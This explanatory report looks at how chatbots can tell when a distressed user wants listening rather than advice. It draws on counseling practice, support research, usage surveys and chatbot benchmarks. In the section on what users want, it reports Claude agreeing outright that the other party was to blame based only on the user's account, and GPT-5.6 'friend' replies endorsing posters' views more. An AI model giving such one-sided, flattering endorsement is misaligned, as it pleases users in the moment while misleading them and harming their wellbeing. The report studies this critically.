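# Recognizing When a User Wants Listening Rather Than Problem Solving

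## What people may want when they tell a chatbot about distress

Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up or get work done. Some also tell them about a quarrel, a diagnosis or a bad day at the office, often without saying what sort of answer they hope for. The chatbot then has to respond by listening, trying to fix things, or doing some of both, usually with only the text to go by and none of the facial expressions, tone of voice or shared history that would guide a friend.

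A user might write, "My coworker presented my idea to the whole team today as if it were theirs. Our manager loved it. I just sat there." The user might then add "I just need to vent," ask "What should I do?", or add nothing. The events are the same in each case and so, as far as anyone can tell, is the hurt. Either added sentence gives a reader a fair idea of how to answer, but without one the reader has to guess.

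An emotional disclosure is a message in which a person describes their distress and the events behind it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to check whether a user shares personal problems or experiences. This category is slightly broader, since a person can mention a divorce while asking about tax without being upset.

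Venting means disclosing distress to express it and get some acknowledgment, without asking for a solution. Advice-seeking means disclosing distress to learn what to do. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, describing venting as open-ended and advice-seeking as more regulated and future-oriented. In a chatbot's reply, listening means responding so that the person can go on and feels understood, without adding solutions. Problem solving means responding with advice, plans, options or information meant to change the situation.

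### Kinds of support

Psychologists commonly sort the help that people give one another into five kinds.

| Kind of support | What the helper offers | After the meeting, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Comfort, sympathy, concern | "That sounds infuriating, and a bit lonely." |
| Esteem | Assurance of the person's worth or ability | "You had an idea good enough to steal." |
| Informational | Advice, facts, feedback on the situation | "Send your manager the dated draft." |
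| Tangible | Time, money or labor | A teammate tells the manager whose idea it was. |
| Belonging | Company, a place in a group | Two colleagues take the user to lunch. |

Listening mostly gives emotional support, often with some esteem support. Advice is the main form of informational support. These categories overlap. Drafting the email to the manager is as much labor as information, and a remark that many people freeze in such meetings is information that mainly comforts. The esteem line in the table accepts the user's claim that the coworker stole the idea. That makes it an endorsement, meaning agreement with the person's account of what happened or who was to blame. Validation only tells the person that the feeling is understandable in the circumstances, which a reply can do without judging what the coworker did.

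Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions about using chatbots for emotional support. Some posters valued validation, companionship, and questions that prompted them to reflect. Others wanted coping strategies, or someone to think with about faith and the meaning of life, a want that doesn't clearly fit any row in the table. Posters liked that chatbots were always available, let them stay anonymous, and spared them from burdening another person. Reddit posters may differ from other people and the study gives no rates, so it is best read as a list of what people can want. Support matching, the idea that help works best when it is the kind a person wants or needs, depends on someone being able to tell these wants apart.

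### What the user says, wants, needs and rates

What people say they want is an imperfect guide to what they actually want. Someone may write "I just need to vent" because asking for help feels like an admission, yet still welcome a suggestion. A person who asks "What should I do?" after a bad meeting may not intend to do anything, and may be hoping to hear that the meeting was as unfair as it felt. What someone wants can also change after a few messages, once they are less angry.

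What users want may also differ from what would do them good. Suppose a user wants to hear that a coworker stole their idea, but the model has only one side of the story. Perhaps the coworker credited the user at the start of the meeting, before the user joined the call, or the two worked out the idea together and each now remembers it as their own. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) treats easy agreement in such cases as a failing in the company's own model, Claude, because it may please the person at the moment and harm their wellbeing later. One pattern Anthropic found was Claude agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

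There is some evidence that how highly users or other people rate a reply is a poor measure of whether it helps, although ratings are tempting to use because they are easy to collect. Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways, with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Compared with the uninstructed replies, the "friend" replies endorsed the poster's view of events more and offered fewer other ways of seeing them, while the "therapist" replies endorsed it less and offered more alternatives. Lay raters found all three versions about equally helpful and desirable, and by majority vote they caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had marked. This gives good reason to think that ordinary raters overlook something clinicians can see. But the lay raters weren't the people who had written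 the posts, and nobody followed the posters to learn whether endorsement hurt them. How much the oversight matters to the person in distress is harder to study.

The four can all coincide, and with a bad day at work they often do. They need separate names because researchers measure different ones. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) scores replies against the goal that the user stated, and states that some users might have preferred a different reply. Anthropic worked from transcripts and acknowledges that these give only a limited view of why people sought guidance and what they did with it afterward.

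Ratings matter because developers use them, or something like them, to train chat models. Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a text but doesn't consistently answer as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example conversations whose replies they want it to imitate. In preference training, the model produces alternative replies to one message, a judge picks the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce replies of that kind. The judge may be a person or another model. Some developers fit a reward model to people's choices and use it to score new replies, while others train directly on the pairs of replies, which is called direct preference optimization. In its work on relationship guidance, Anthropic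 describes a version of preference training in which Claude wrote two responses to each invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written account of how the model should behave. Whether preference training also produces the advice default, a tendency to offer solutions whether or not the user wanted them, is disputed.

### Failing to recognize a wish and failing to obey one

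Suppose a user who wants listening tells a chatbot the coworker story and gets a five-step plan. If the user also wrote "I just need to vent," the chatbot failed to follow a stated wish, but if the user sent only the story, the same reply could be a failure to recognize an unstated one.

Researchers do not always distinguish recognizing that a user wants listening from obeying a request for it. Ariel and Laban built the Goal Displacement Benchmark, a set of 230 invented scenarios for testing whether a model's reply serves what the user asked for. In 35 of them, the user is distressed and the goal is emotional support. These scenarios test for what they call reverse displacement, in which the model offers unrequested problem solving instead. Ariel and Laban attribute this failure to a deficit in recognizing when warmth is the goal, but they also describe the prompts as asking for empathy alone,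 and their own example is "I just need to vent." A model that answers that with a plan has missed an instruction, so the benchmark is better evidence about obeying than about recognizing. Their wording still has some merit, because a model might treat "vent" as information about the user's mood and adjust its tone without treating it as a limit on what the reply should contain.

Chi and colleagues come closer to testing recognition. They took posts from Reddit communities for venting and for advice, then removed any that contained "vent," "venting," "advice" or "advise," so that what the writer wanted had to be inferred from the rest of the text. They labeled each post by the community where it appeared. That is a reasonable proxy for the writer's wish, though some people who post in a venting forum would surely welcome useful advice.

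The two failures call for different remedies. A model that ignores a plain request needs to follow instructions better, and developers can check progress by comparing the reply with the request. Recognizing what users want when they don't state it requires evidence about what people who write in a certain way tend to want. Even perfect evidence would give only probabilities, because two people could send the coworker story word for word and want opposite things.

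### How common these conversations are

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who had used them to search for information. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share using them for emotional support or advice at 20% among adults under 30, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 2% among those 65 and over.

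Other surveys report shares well above and well below this. Chi and colleagues cite research in which nearly a quarter of US adults used language models for mental health support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of 584 generative AI users in Israel had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The share rose to 47% among those in severe distress, according to a Hebrew article, *In an Israeli survey, 47% of AI users who reported severe distress turned to it for support* (Blizovsky, 2026). *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 students in England used chatbots for this purpose, and nearly all of those also sought help elsewhere. Some of the spread comes from whom the researchers asked, since the share will be larger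 among AI users than among everybody. Some comes from the wording. Teenagers who complain to a chatbot about a teacher may not count that as "mental health support" because the phrase sounds like treatment. Pew's question combines "emotional support or advice" in one item, so its 10% cannot be divided into people who wanted listening and people who wanted a plan.

The companies count conversations or messages instead of people, and their shares are smaller. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs. Most of those centered on interpersonal advice and coaching, while companionship and roleplay together were less than 0.5% of all conversations. The company's 2026 study found that roughly 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations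 sought personal guidance. It counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, whether or not they were upset, so the two figures don't show that such use doubled in a year. The coworker message would fit the 2026 definition with "What should I do?" but not with "I just need to vent."

In 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action, which includes venting about a coworker but excludes asking for advice about one. Expressing also covers play and idle exploration, so 11% is far too high as an estimate of venting. By topic, relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion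 Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is more than 47 million messages a day at the volume given in the title.

Companies publish only totals, so it is harder to learn what such conversations contain. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A classifier labeled about a fifth of conversations as expressing by the end of the period, a share that rose by nearly 14 percentage points within the same users. But it applied the label too often. In a hand check of 194 conversations, only 35% of those it labeled as expressing were correct, though it found 78% of the real ones. Correcting for these error rates suggests a true share closer to 9%.

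One of the researchers then read 100 of the "expressing" conversations from each country in full. Nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task, and the request was usually about what the user had disclosed. For example, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A user in Nigeria had paid a large sum to an online seller who went silent, and asked what to do. No second reader checked these judgments, and the donors were people who do paid online tasks. The researcher also classified whole conversations, so a person who opens with only the story and asks for advice four messages later is counted as making a request, although the model had to write its first reply before the request came.

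## What listening consists of in a written reply

A person can listen without saying much, because nods, eye contact and an occasional "mm-hm" show the speaker that someone is following. A chatbot can't do any of these and has to reply to every message, so its words have to show that it is listening. Counselors have long taught which words to use, though mostly for spoken conversation.

### Listening as counselors teach it

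Much of this teaching goes back to Carl Rogers, an American psychologist who thought people make progress when a therapist understands them accurately and accepts them without judgment. *Putting Listening in Its Place* (Bodie, 2016) lists four things that listeners in this tradition do verbally: paraphrase, reflect feelings, check their assumptions and ask questions. Rogers wanted a paraphrase to capture a speaker's "total meaning," which *Supportive Communication and the Adequate Paraphrase* (Bodie, Cannava and Vickery, 2016) explains as the content of the story plus the feelings that go with it. The user in the coworker story never names a feeling, so a Rogerian listener would have to infer it from "I just sat there."

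The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people who are ambivalent about a change, such as drinking less. Counselors learn four basic skills: asking open questions, which call for more than a yes or no; affirming a particular strength or effort; reflecting what the person said or implied in the counselor's own words; and summarizing several of those points together. They also learn to hold back the "righting reflex," the urge to fix what is wrong. But they do steer the conversation by dwelling on whatever the client says in favor of changing. Someone venting about a coworker may not be considering any change, so a chatbot that borrows these skills has to leave out the steering.

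Clara Hill, a counseling psychologist, puts listening before advice. In her model, the helper starts with exploration, mostly by restating, reflecting and asking open questions. Helper and client then work toward insight into why the client feels or acts as they do. They turn to action last, and information and direct guidance belong in that stage. By this standard, a five-step plan in reply to the coworker message could be good advice given two stages too early. But Hill had in mind clients who want to make progress, and a person who is venting may want only the exploration.

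### Simple and complex reflections

*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) gives rules for scoring recorded sessions that distinguish kinds of reply more sharply than most textbooks do. A simple reflection adds little or no meaning to what the client said, while a complex reflection adds a good deal, often by stating something the client meant but didn't say. In one example, a client complains about a relative's third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one.

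| Reply to the coworker message | Kind of reply | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| "Your coworker presented your idea as if it were theirs, your manager loved it, and you just sat there." | Parroting | Simple reflection |
| "That was a hard meeting to sit through." | Simple reflection | Simple reflection |
| "Part of what hurts is that you didn't speak up." | Complex reflection | Complex reflection |
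| "Email your manager the dated draft tonight." | Advice | Persuade |

The parroted reply shows only that the message arrived. Palo Alto University's guidance asks clinicians to restate what a client said without parroting, but the coding rules would probably give a parroted sentence the same credit as a good simple reflection. The complex reflection is a guess. The user may not be ashamed of staying quiet, but stunned that a friend would do this. The user can correct a wrong guess and may say more in doing so, but a string of wrong guesses is a serious problem. Moyers and colleagues have coders rate empathy for the whole session from 1 to 5. A clinician whose reflections often misread the client gets a 2, and one who only asks for facts gets a 1.

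Punctuation matters more in a chat than it does aloud. After a reflection such as "You're upset with yourself for not speaking up", the user can carry on with the story without responding to it, but "Are you upset with yourself for not speaking up?" is a question the user is expected to answer.

### How coders count reflections, questions and advice

Coders work through the session one "volley" at a time, meaning a stretch of the clinician's talk that the client doesn't interrupt. They count at most one reflection and one question per volley, and they count the reflection as complex if any reflection in the volley was complex. Moyers and colleagues suggest that a fair clinician offers at least one reflection for each question and makes 40% of reflections complex, while a good one offers two per question and makes half of them complex. These thresholds come from expert opinion, with no data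 yet to validate them.

If each chatbot message counts as one volley, a chatbot that always reflects once and closes with a question cannot exceed one reflection per question, the "fair" ratio. To reach two to one, it would have to leave the question out of half its messages. Under the manual, coders also ignore vague praise such as "You did great!" and "I am really proud of you," and they usually stop counting a specific affirmation after the clinician has used it two or three times.

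Advice counts against the clinician, under the code "Persuade," unless the client has in some way given permission. A client gives permission by asking what to do. A clinician can also ask first ("Would it help to talk about how to raise this with your manager?") or add words that leave the client free to ignore the suggestion. Neutral information has a separate code and carries no penalty. A clinician may therefore tell a heart patient that rehabilitation is the best choice for most people in that situation, but calling it "the best choice for you" counts as persuasion. This distinction seems a little lenient, since a user who wanted only to be heard may still take "some people follow up with their manager in writing" as advice.

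The permission rule fits two of the three versions of the coworker message well. A user who asks "What should I do?" grants permission, and one who says "I just need to vent" fairly plainly withholds it. When the user sends only the story, a clinician following the rule would ask before advising. But the codes are a poor measure of how much advice a chatbot gives. Each code counts once per volley, so a single suggestion and a five-step plan would both score as one "Persuade." Moyers and colleagues also warn that their system has limited value when the clinician isn't steering toward a particular change, as is the case for anyone listening to a person vent.

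### Levels of validation

A reflection can be accurate and still leave the person wondering whether the feeling is reasonable. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who created dialectical behavior therapy, described six levels at which a therapist can validate a client. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) turned these levels into a scoring scale for AI companions. In the study, 28 models each held 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users, in Chinese and again in English. A panel of three judge models then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on ten abilities, including emotional validation.

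| Linehan's level | In reply to the coworker message | CompanionBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paying attention | "I'm here. Go on." | About 2 |
| 2. Reflecting accurately | "That was a hard meeting to sit through." | About 4 |
| 3. Voicing what is unsaid | "Part of what hurts is that you didn't speak up." | 5 to 6 |
| 4. Making sense of the reaction from the person's history | "You said this happened at your last job too, so of course it hit hard." | About 7 |
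| 5. Treating the reaction as normal in the circumstances | "Plenty of people would freeze if that happened in front of their manager." | About 8 |
| 6. Being genuine, as one equal to another | No set phrase; plain talk that treats the user as capable | 9 to 10 |

The fourth reply is only possible if the user has mentioned a last job. A model that has read three sentences has almost no history to draw on and would have to invent some to reply at that level. The fifth reply calls freezing understandable without judging whose idea it was, so it avoids endorsement. It can still go wrong. Liu and colleagues have the judges mark down a reply that uses "everyone feels this way" to dismiss what is particular about someone's trouble. The judges also mark down "at least you still have" consolations, early silver linings, and labels such as "classic 30-something burnout."

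Linehan's fifth level of validation can also be expressed through action. If someone brings a problem, helping with it may be the most convincing way to show that the problem is real, unless the person only wanted to be heard. A therapist who follows Linehan would therefore see validation and problem solving as compatible, but would find it as hard as anyone else to tell which one the person came for.

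Linehan arranged the levels so that the higher ones build on the lower, which gives the ranking some basis, but the study doesn't show that a person feels better after a reply scored 8 than after one scored 5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human or counselor baseline and had not yet compared the judges' scores with experts' scores. The top level is also an awkward fit for a chatbot, because although a judge model can detect whether a reply reads as genuine, it's hard to know what being more genuine would mean for a chatbot.

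Another of the ten abilities, which Liu and colleagues call holding ambiguity, is closer to what this report means by listening. A model scores lowest if it starts solving the problem in the first turn or two, and highest if it can send a message with no advice or questions when the user needs that. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married next year. The warmest-sounding reply tells her the fear is normal, predicts that the couple will be happy and suggests talking to him, and she withdraws, answering only "mm." A cooler reply says she seems to see marriage as giving up her own say, and she answers that losing control of her life is the biggest thing. The example illustrates how a reply can be kind and normalize a feeling but miss what the person was trying to say. The researchers wrote these replies themselves, so they show what the researchers meant to reward but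 aren't evidence about real users.

The simulated users held back their deeper concerns until a model's replies earned them. The depth of these disclosures correlated only weakly (0.25) with the judges' overall scores for the models. Nearly all the models reached about the same depth, which alone would keep the correlation low, so the weak correlation is not good evidence that judges reward fine phrases over real listening.

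### Experiments with ordinary listeners

Therapists have training, time and a client who came for therapy. A chatbot user who has had a bad day at work is more like someone talking to a friend or a stranger, so experiments outside the clinic are more relevant here. The broadest evidence concerns "person-centered" messages, which acknowledge a person's feelings and encourage them to explore those feelings. Bodie cites a review of 23 studies with more than 5,000 participants in which people consistently judged such messages better than ones that told them how to feel or act. Most of those participants only imagined being upset before reading a message, so the results may not apply to people who are actually upset.

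In an experiment that Bodie describes, Susanne Jones trained nine students to vary how person-centered their words were and how much warmth they showed through eye contact and other body language. She then had other students tell them about a recent upsetting event. The words did more than the body language to make people feel better. That is encouraging for a chatbot, which has only words, although every listener in the study was also visibly present. When Bodie's team showed 72 of these conversations to other people, the words and body language together explained only a little of the variation in how good a listener each student seemed. Outsiders may be poor judges of this, or good listening may depend on details that neither measure captures.

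*The Relative Effectiveness of Active Listening in Initial Interactions* (Weger, Bell and colleagues, 2014) compared active listening with advice. In the study, 115 students each talked for about five minutes with a stranger who was in fact one of ten trained helpers. Each pair discussed their weekend plans and their biggest disappointment with the university. A die roll decided whether the helper would paraphrase and ask questions, give unsolicited advice, or only acknowledge what the student said with "I see" and "OK."

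Students who got active listening felt most understood, averaging 17.3 on a scale from −32 to 32, compared with 14.5 for advice and 11.8 for acknowledgment alone. The gap between listening and advice is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Students who got either active listening or advice were more satisfied with the conversation and liked their partner more than those who got only acknowledgment, but the differences between the listening and advice groups were not statistically significant.

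Even this modest gap may overstate the advantage of active listening. The helpers had about four hours of training in it and one hour in giving advice, and some of the advice was poor. One helper recommended deep-sea fishing for swordfish to a student who planned to take a boat out and maybe fish, and kept recommending it after hearing that there weren't really any swordfish there. The active listeners also did more than paraphrase. One restated a complaint about clashing class times and added, "I would be frustrated too," which is validation. The scale also includes emotions that tend to go with being understood, such as pleasure and relaxation, so a pleasant chat could raise the score by itself.

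On the other hand, nobody in the study was in much distress, and feeling understood may matter more after a diagnosis than after a scheduling problem. The safest conclusion is that active listening has a small advantage in making people feel understood, and that ordinary people don't think less of a stranger for a bit of unrequested advice. The result for bare acknowledgment is firmer, since it did worst on all three measures. It would probably do even worse in a chat, where the user can't see the face of whoever is saying "I see."

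Bodie, Cannava and Vickery tested which paraphrases work by having 215 students read one of three accounts of a problem and rate four paraphrases of about 44 words each for helpfulness, sensitivity and supportiveness. One paraphrase covered the events, one the background, and one the speaker's evaluation of the events, including feelings. The last combined all three, as Rogers's "total meaning" would require. The researchers predicted that ratings would rise in that order, but the four paraphrases did equally well in five of nine tests. Where they differed, the events-only version tended to come last, and the background version did as well as the full one. The full paraphrase averaged only 3.1 out of 5 for supportiveness.

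Bodie and colleagues conclude that advice such as "paraphrase what someone says" is too crude to pass on to ordinary helpers, and their own materials suggest why. In one account, a student has done badly on an exam. The professor might later supervise the student's graduate work, and the account ends with the student sensing the professor's disappointment in class. Only one of the four paraphrases, the background one, mentions the professor, and none mentions the disappointment. The supposedly complete paraphrase covers the studying, the blanks left on the page and the answers found later, but it misses the point of the story, much as a reply to the coworker message would if it summarized the meeting and skipped "I just sat there." The experiment is therefore weak evidence against reflection done well, and better evidence that a listener can restate the right categories of information and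 still choose the wrong details.

### ELIZA and reflection by formula

A famous early program gives reason to suspect that reflection is only a formula. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist. ELIZA searched a message for keywords, changed "my" to "your," and fitted the user's own phrase into a stock sentence. A script of this kind might answer the coworker message with "Tell me more about your coworker" or "Why do you say your manager loved it?" Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about nearly anything without seeming ignorant of the world. The program understood nothing, yet people confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

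ELIZA shows that people will open up in response to very little. Its replies would count as questions and occasionally as simple reflections, but it could produce a good complex reflection only by luck. To get from "I just sat there" to the thought that the user is angry at having stayed silent, a listener has to know something about meetings, managers and pride, which swapping pronouns can't supply. Parroting follows a formula, but nobody in 1966 could write one for complex reflection, which counselors value more.

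This answer worked better before language models. Current models can easily produce complex reflections, so the skill no longer distinguishes people from programs. The remaining objection is that listening requires someone who listens, so a program's reply is an imitation, however apt. Users don't seem much troubled by this. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* analyzed conversations with Wysa, a mental health chatbot, and found expressions of gratitude from 212 users, one of whom thanked it for "always listening to me." Only three remarked that it wasn't human, and they were understanding about it. But people who find a chatbot hollow are likely to leave without saying so, and thanks can be mere politeness. Experiments that vary only who people believe wrote a reply are a better test.

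### Feeling heard by a known AI

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people replies written by an AI or a human and varied whether the replies were labeled as AI or human. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which summarizes the results, people generally found the AI's replies more supportive and responsive. They also felt more heard when they believed a human had written to them. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly canceled out, so people felt equally heard by the AI and the human.

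Later experiments have found the same penalty. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote every reply in one experiment, and the replies were randomly labeled as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labeled human as more empathetic, but rated those lower the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that, among about 1,050 ratings, advice labeled as human seemed more empathic than advice labeled as AI by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Advice labeled as coming from both a human and an AI did no better than advice labeled as AI alone. A second study found the same pattern. The penalty may be larger or smaller for a reply to someone in distress, since giving medical advice is different from listening.

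Chatbot users already know that an AI is replying, so the most relevant results are those for accurately labeled AI replies. These are fairly favorable, since an AI's words can make up for people's tendency to rate a reply lower when they know an AI wrote it. However, the researchers in these experiments decided who would answer. When people can choose, according to the title of the later paper, they choose human empathy even while rating the AI's higher. People who tell a chatbot about a bad day have chosen differently, at least for the moment, perhaps because they mind the label less or because nobody else was awake.

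## When advice helps and when it hurts

Counselors and communication researchers often recommend listening before giving advice. They argue, roughly, that people in distress often don't want advice, that unwanted advice does them some harm, and that a helper who listens first loses little because the advice can come later. So a helper who is unsure what someone wants should start by listening. All three claims can be tested empirically, and some hold up better than others.

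### Whether distressed people want advice

People in distress tend to want comfort. Some studies have found that emotional support is among the kinds of help people most want from those close to them (Burleson, 2003). In earlier research by Rimé, cited in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012), most people said they told others about a bad experience because they wanted support, validation or comfort, and few wanted help seeing the event differently.

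But someone can want both comfort and advice. Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021), in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, asked 100 people in the United States to write about something making them anxious and something making them sad. For each, the writers rated how helpful advice and emotional support would be, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Another 88 people read some of these accounts, wrote supportive replies, and rated how helpful advice and emotional support would be for the writer.

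| Who rated | The writer's emotion | Advice | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Anxiety | 7.05 | 6.93 |
| Helpers | Anxiety | 7.91 | 6.78 |
| Writers | Sadness | 6.43 | 7.11 |
| Helpers | Sadness | 6.68 | 7.99 |

Anxious writers valued advice and emotional support about equally. Sad writers preferred emotional support but still rated advice well above 5, or "somewhat helpful." Helpers expected much larger differences, and thought anxious people would get a good deal more from advice than from comfort. All of these ratings were predictions about help nobody had received yet, and Shu and colleagues recruited only people who wanted support from others. Even so, the claim that distressed people don't want advice looks too strong. Many want it along with comfort, though anxious people seem to favor it less than their helpers expect.

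### Support matching

Whether advice is welcome may also depend on whether the problem can be solved. In 1990 the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed a version of support matching in which the right kind of help depends on what the problem requires, as the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* summarizes it. They predicted that practical help, including advice, would do the most good when a person could control the problem, and emotional support when the person couldn't. Practice questions could help someone with a job interview on Friday, but no advice will bring back a father who has died. Many problems are only partly controllable. The user in the coworker story can still write to the manager, but can't go back and speak up in the meeting.

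Studies of what supporters actually say and do had seldom found consistent evidence that such support protects people from stress, Goldsmith (2010) notes in *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*. The idea of matching support to people's needs appealed to researchers partly because it might explain these disappointing results. One possible reason for them was that early studies had treated the bereaved, the ill and the unemployed as if they all needed the same thing.

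Tests of matching have found only limited evidence for it. In one, 60 married people told their spouses about something stressful, and observers rated how controllable it was. Spouses gave information most often when the person had a lot of control, as the theory would recommend. But information was the only one of the five kinds of support whose evaluations varied with control. A study of 59 couples also found only partial evidence when it defined matching by what the person had just said, with emotional support matching a disclosure of emotion and information matching a request for it.

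Shu and colleagues found a similar pattern. They reasoned that advice should suit anxiety better than sadness, because anxiety signals a threat that action might avert, while sadness signals a loss that nothing can undo. The writers rated advice about 0.6 points lower for sadness than for anxiety, but they rated emotional support about the same for both. The ratings therefore seem to support the prediction about advice more than the one about emotional support. People value emotional support whether or not they can do anything about the problem, which is a good reason to start with comfort when the kind of problem is unclear.

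### Why advice can sting

Feng and Magen (2016), in *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, use the idea of "face," the image of themselves that people want others to respect, to explain why unwanted advice can hurt. Advice implies that the person doesn't know what to do or can't cope alone. It also pushes them toward a particular choice, which can feel like interference. Telling a user "Email your manager the dated draft tonight" suggests that they hadn't thought of it, and if they would rather let the matter go, they now have to explain why or ignore the suggestion. People may care less about looking incompetent to a chatbot than to a friend, but a user who wanted to be heard could still feel misunderstood.

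It is unclear how much harm unrequested advice does. Feng and Magen cite research linking it to greater stress, depression and loneliness, and a study in which too much support from a spouse was a bigger risk to a marriage than too little. But people who are struggling probably get more advice, so in some cases their problems may have led to the advice. Other studies they cite found that unrequested support made people feel more connected. In the experiment by Weger and colleagues, students liked strangers who gave unrequested advice about as much as strangers who listened actively. Unrequested advice probably does little harm when the trouble is mild and the adviser doesn't insist. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may react quite differently, but these studies don't show whether that is so.

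### Comfort, then questions, then advice

Advice may be easier to take when it comes last. In 2009 Bo Feng, a communication researcher, proposed that helpers first offer emotional support, then ask about the problem and analyze it with the person, and only then give advice. The support should make the person more willing to hear advice, and the questions should keep the helper from suggesting something the person has already tried.

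Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested this order on 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each read one version of a conversation in which a friend advised them about a failed exam or an underpaid job. The advice was the same in every version, but the emotional support and the questions came before it, after it, or not at all. The students rated how good the advice was and how likely they would be to follow it, both from 1 to 7.

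| What went with the advice | Quality of the advice | Intention to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support before it | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Emotional support after it | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No emotional support | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Questions before it | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Questions after it | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| No questions | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Putting comfort or questions before the advice raised ratings of both quality and intention to act by about half a point compared with leaving them out. When the friend did both, comforting before asking scored higher than asking before comforting, 5.68 to 5.14 for quality and 6.11 to 5.64 for intention. The full sequence of comfort, questions and then advice had its clearest advantage in intention. Its quality score was slightly below the average for all the versions that put emotional support before the advice, so at least one other version must have scored higher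 on quality.

The case for comforting before advising is stronger than the case for asking questions first. Feng's 2009 experiment, with European American participants, found no benefit from asking questions before advising. Comfort also seems to help in real conversations. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, Severen, Branch and colleagues had 228 people discuss a current problem with a friend. The quality of the friend's comfort affected how polite and sound the advice seemed, which in turn affected how people received it. This fits the idea that advice hurts when it implies incompetence, because a friend who has just taken someone's feelings seriously is less likely to seem condescending.

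Feng expected comforting someone before giving advice to matter more to Americans, reasoning that Chinese participants would accept advice more readily without it. The American students rated advice that came with emotional support higher than the Chinese students did (5.81 against 5.41), but they also rated advice higher in general. The benefit of comforting first didn't differ detectably between the two countries.

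In both of Feng's scenarios the person says they don't know what to do, which more or less invites advice. Feng suspects that the order of comfort, questions and advice would matter more when nobody has asked for advice, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it. A chatbot could easily follow the order by comforting and asking questions in one message and advising in the next. If it puts comfort, three questions and a five-step plan into a single reply, the order is right, but it has advised without waiting for the answers.

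### What listening alone can leave out

Some people want to know what to do. Good advice is valuable to them, and they miss out on it if they ask for help with a problem and get only sympathy. In Feng's experiment, advice given without any comfort still averaged 5.15 out of 7 for quality, though Feng had used research into what makes advice work to write good advice. In Feng's dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, Chinese and American students responded better to advice when the adviser was polite, explained why the step would work and how to take it, and addressed its limitations.

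Comfort alone may also do little to change how an event affects someone. Nils and Rimé showed 89 people a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told some listeners to be warm and others to stay emotionally neutral. In each group, they had told about half to offer a more hopeful view of the film and the rest to offer no opinion. The hopeful view was that such footage had helped to bring in tougher laws, close the cattle markets and put Nazis on trial, and that people also do a great deal of good.

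Afterward the viewers rated how much the film had upset them, from 1 to 10. Those who had heard the hopeful view averaged 6.2, compared with 7.1 for the others. Two days later all but eight watched the film again, and the gap widened to 5.7 against 7.1. Viewers with a warm listener were more upset than the rest just after the conversation (7.0 against 6.2), but two days later warmth made no detectable difference to how upset they were. Warmth did make people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but only on the first day. Viewers with a warm listener also tended to say that the conversation had helped them more, although that difference was not statistically significant.

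This is fairly good evidence that comfort can make people feel better while leaving them just as upset by what happened. It is weaker evidence for advice, because reframing (offering a new way to see an event) doesn't tell anyone what to do, and the film gave its viewers no problem to solve. The listeners also had a list of encouraging facts to use. If a chatbot told the user in the coworker story that at least the manager loved the idea, that would also be reframing, but it would probably annoy the user.

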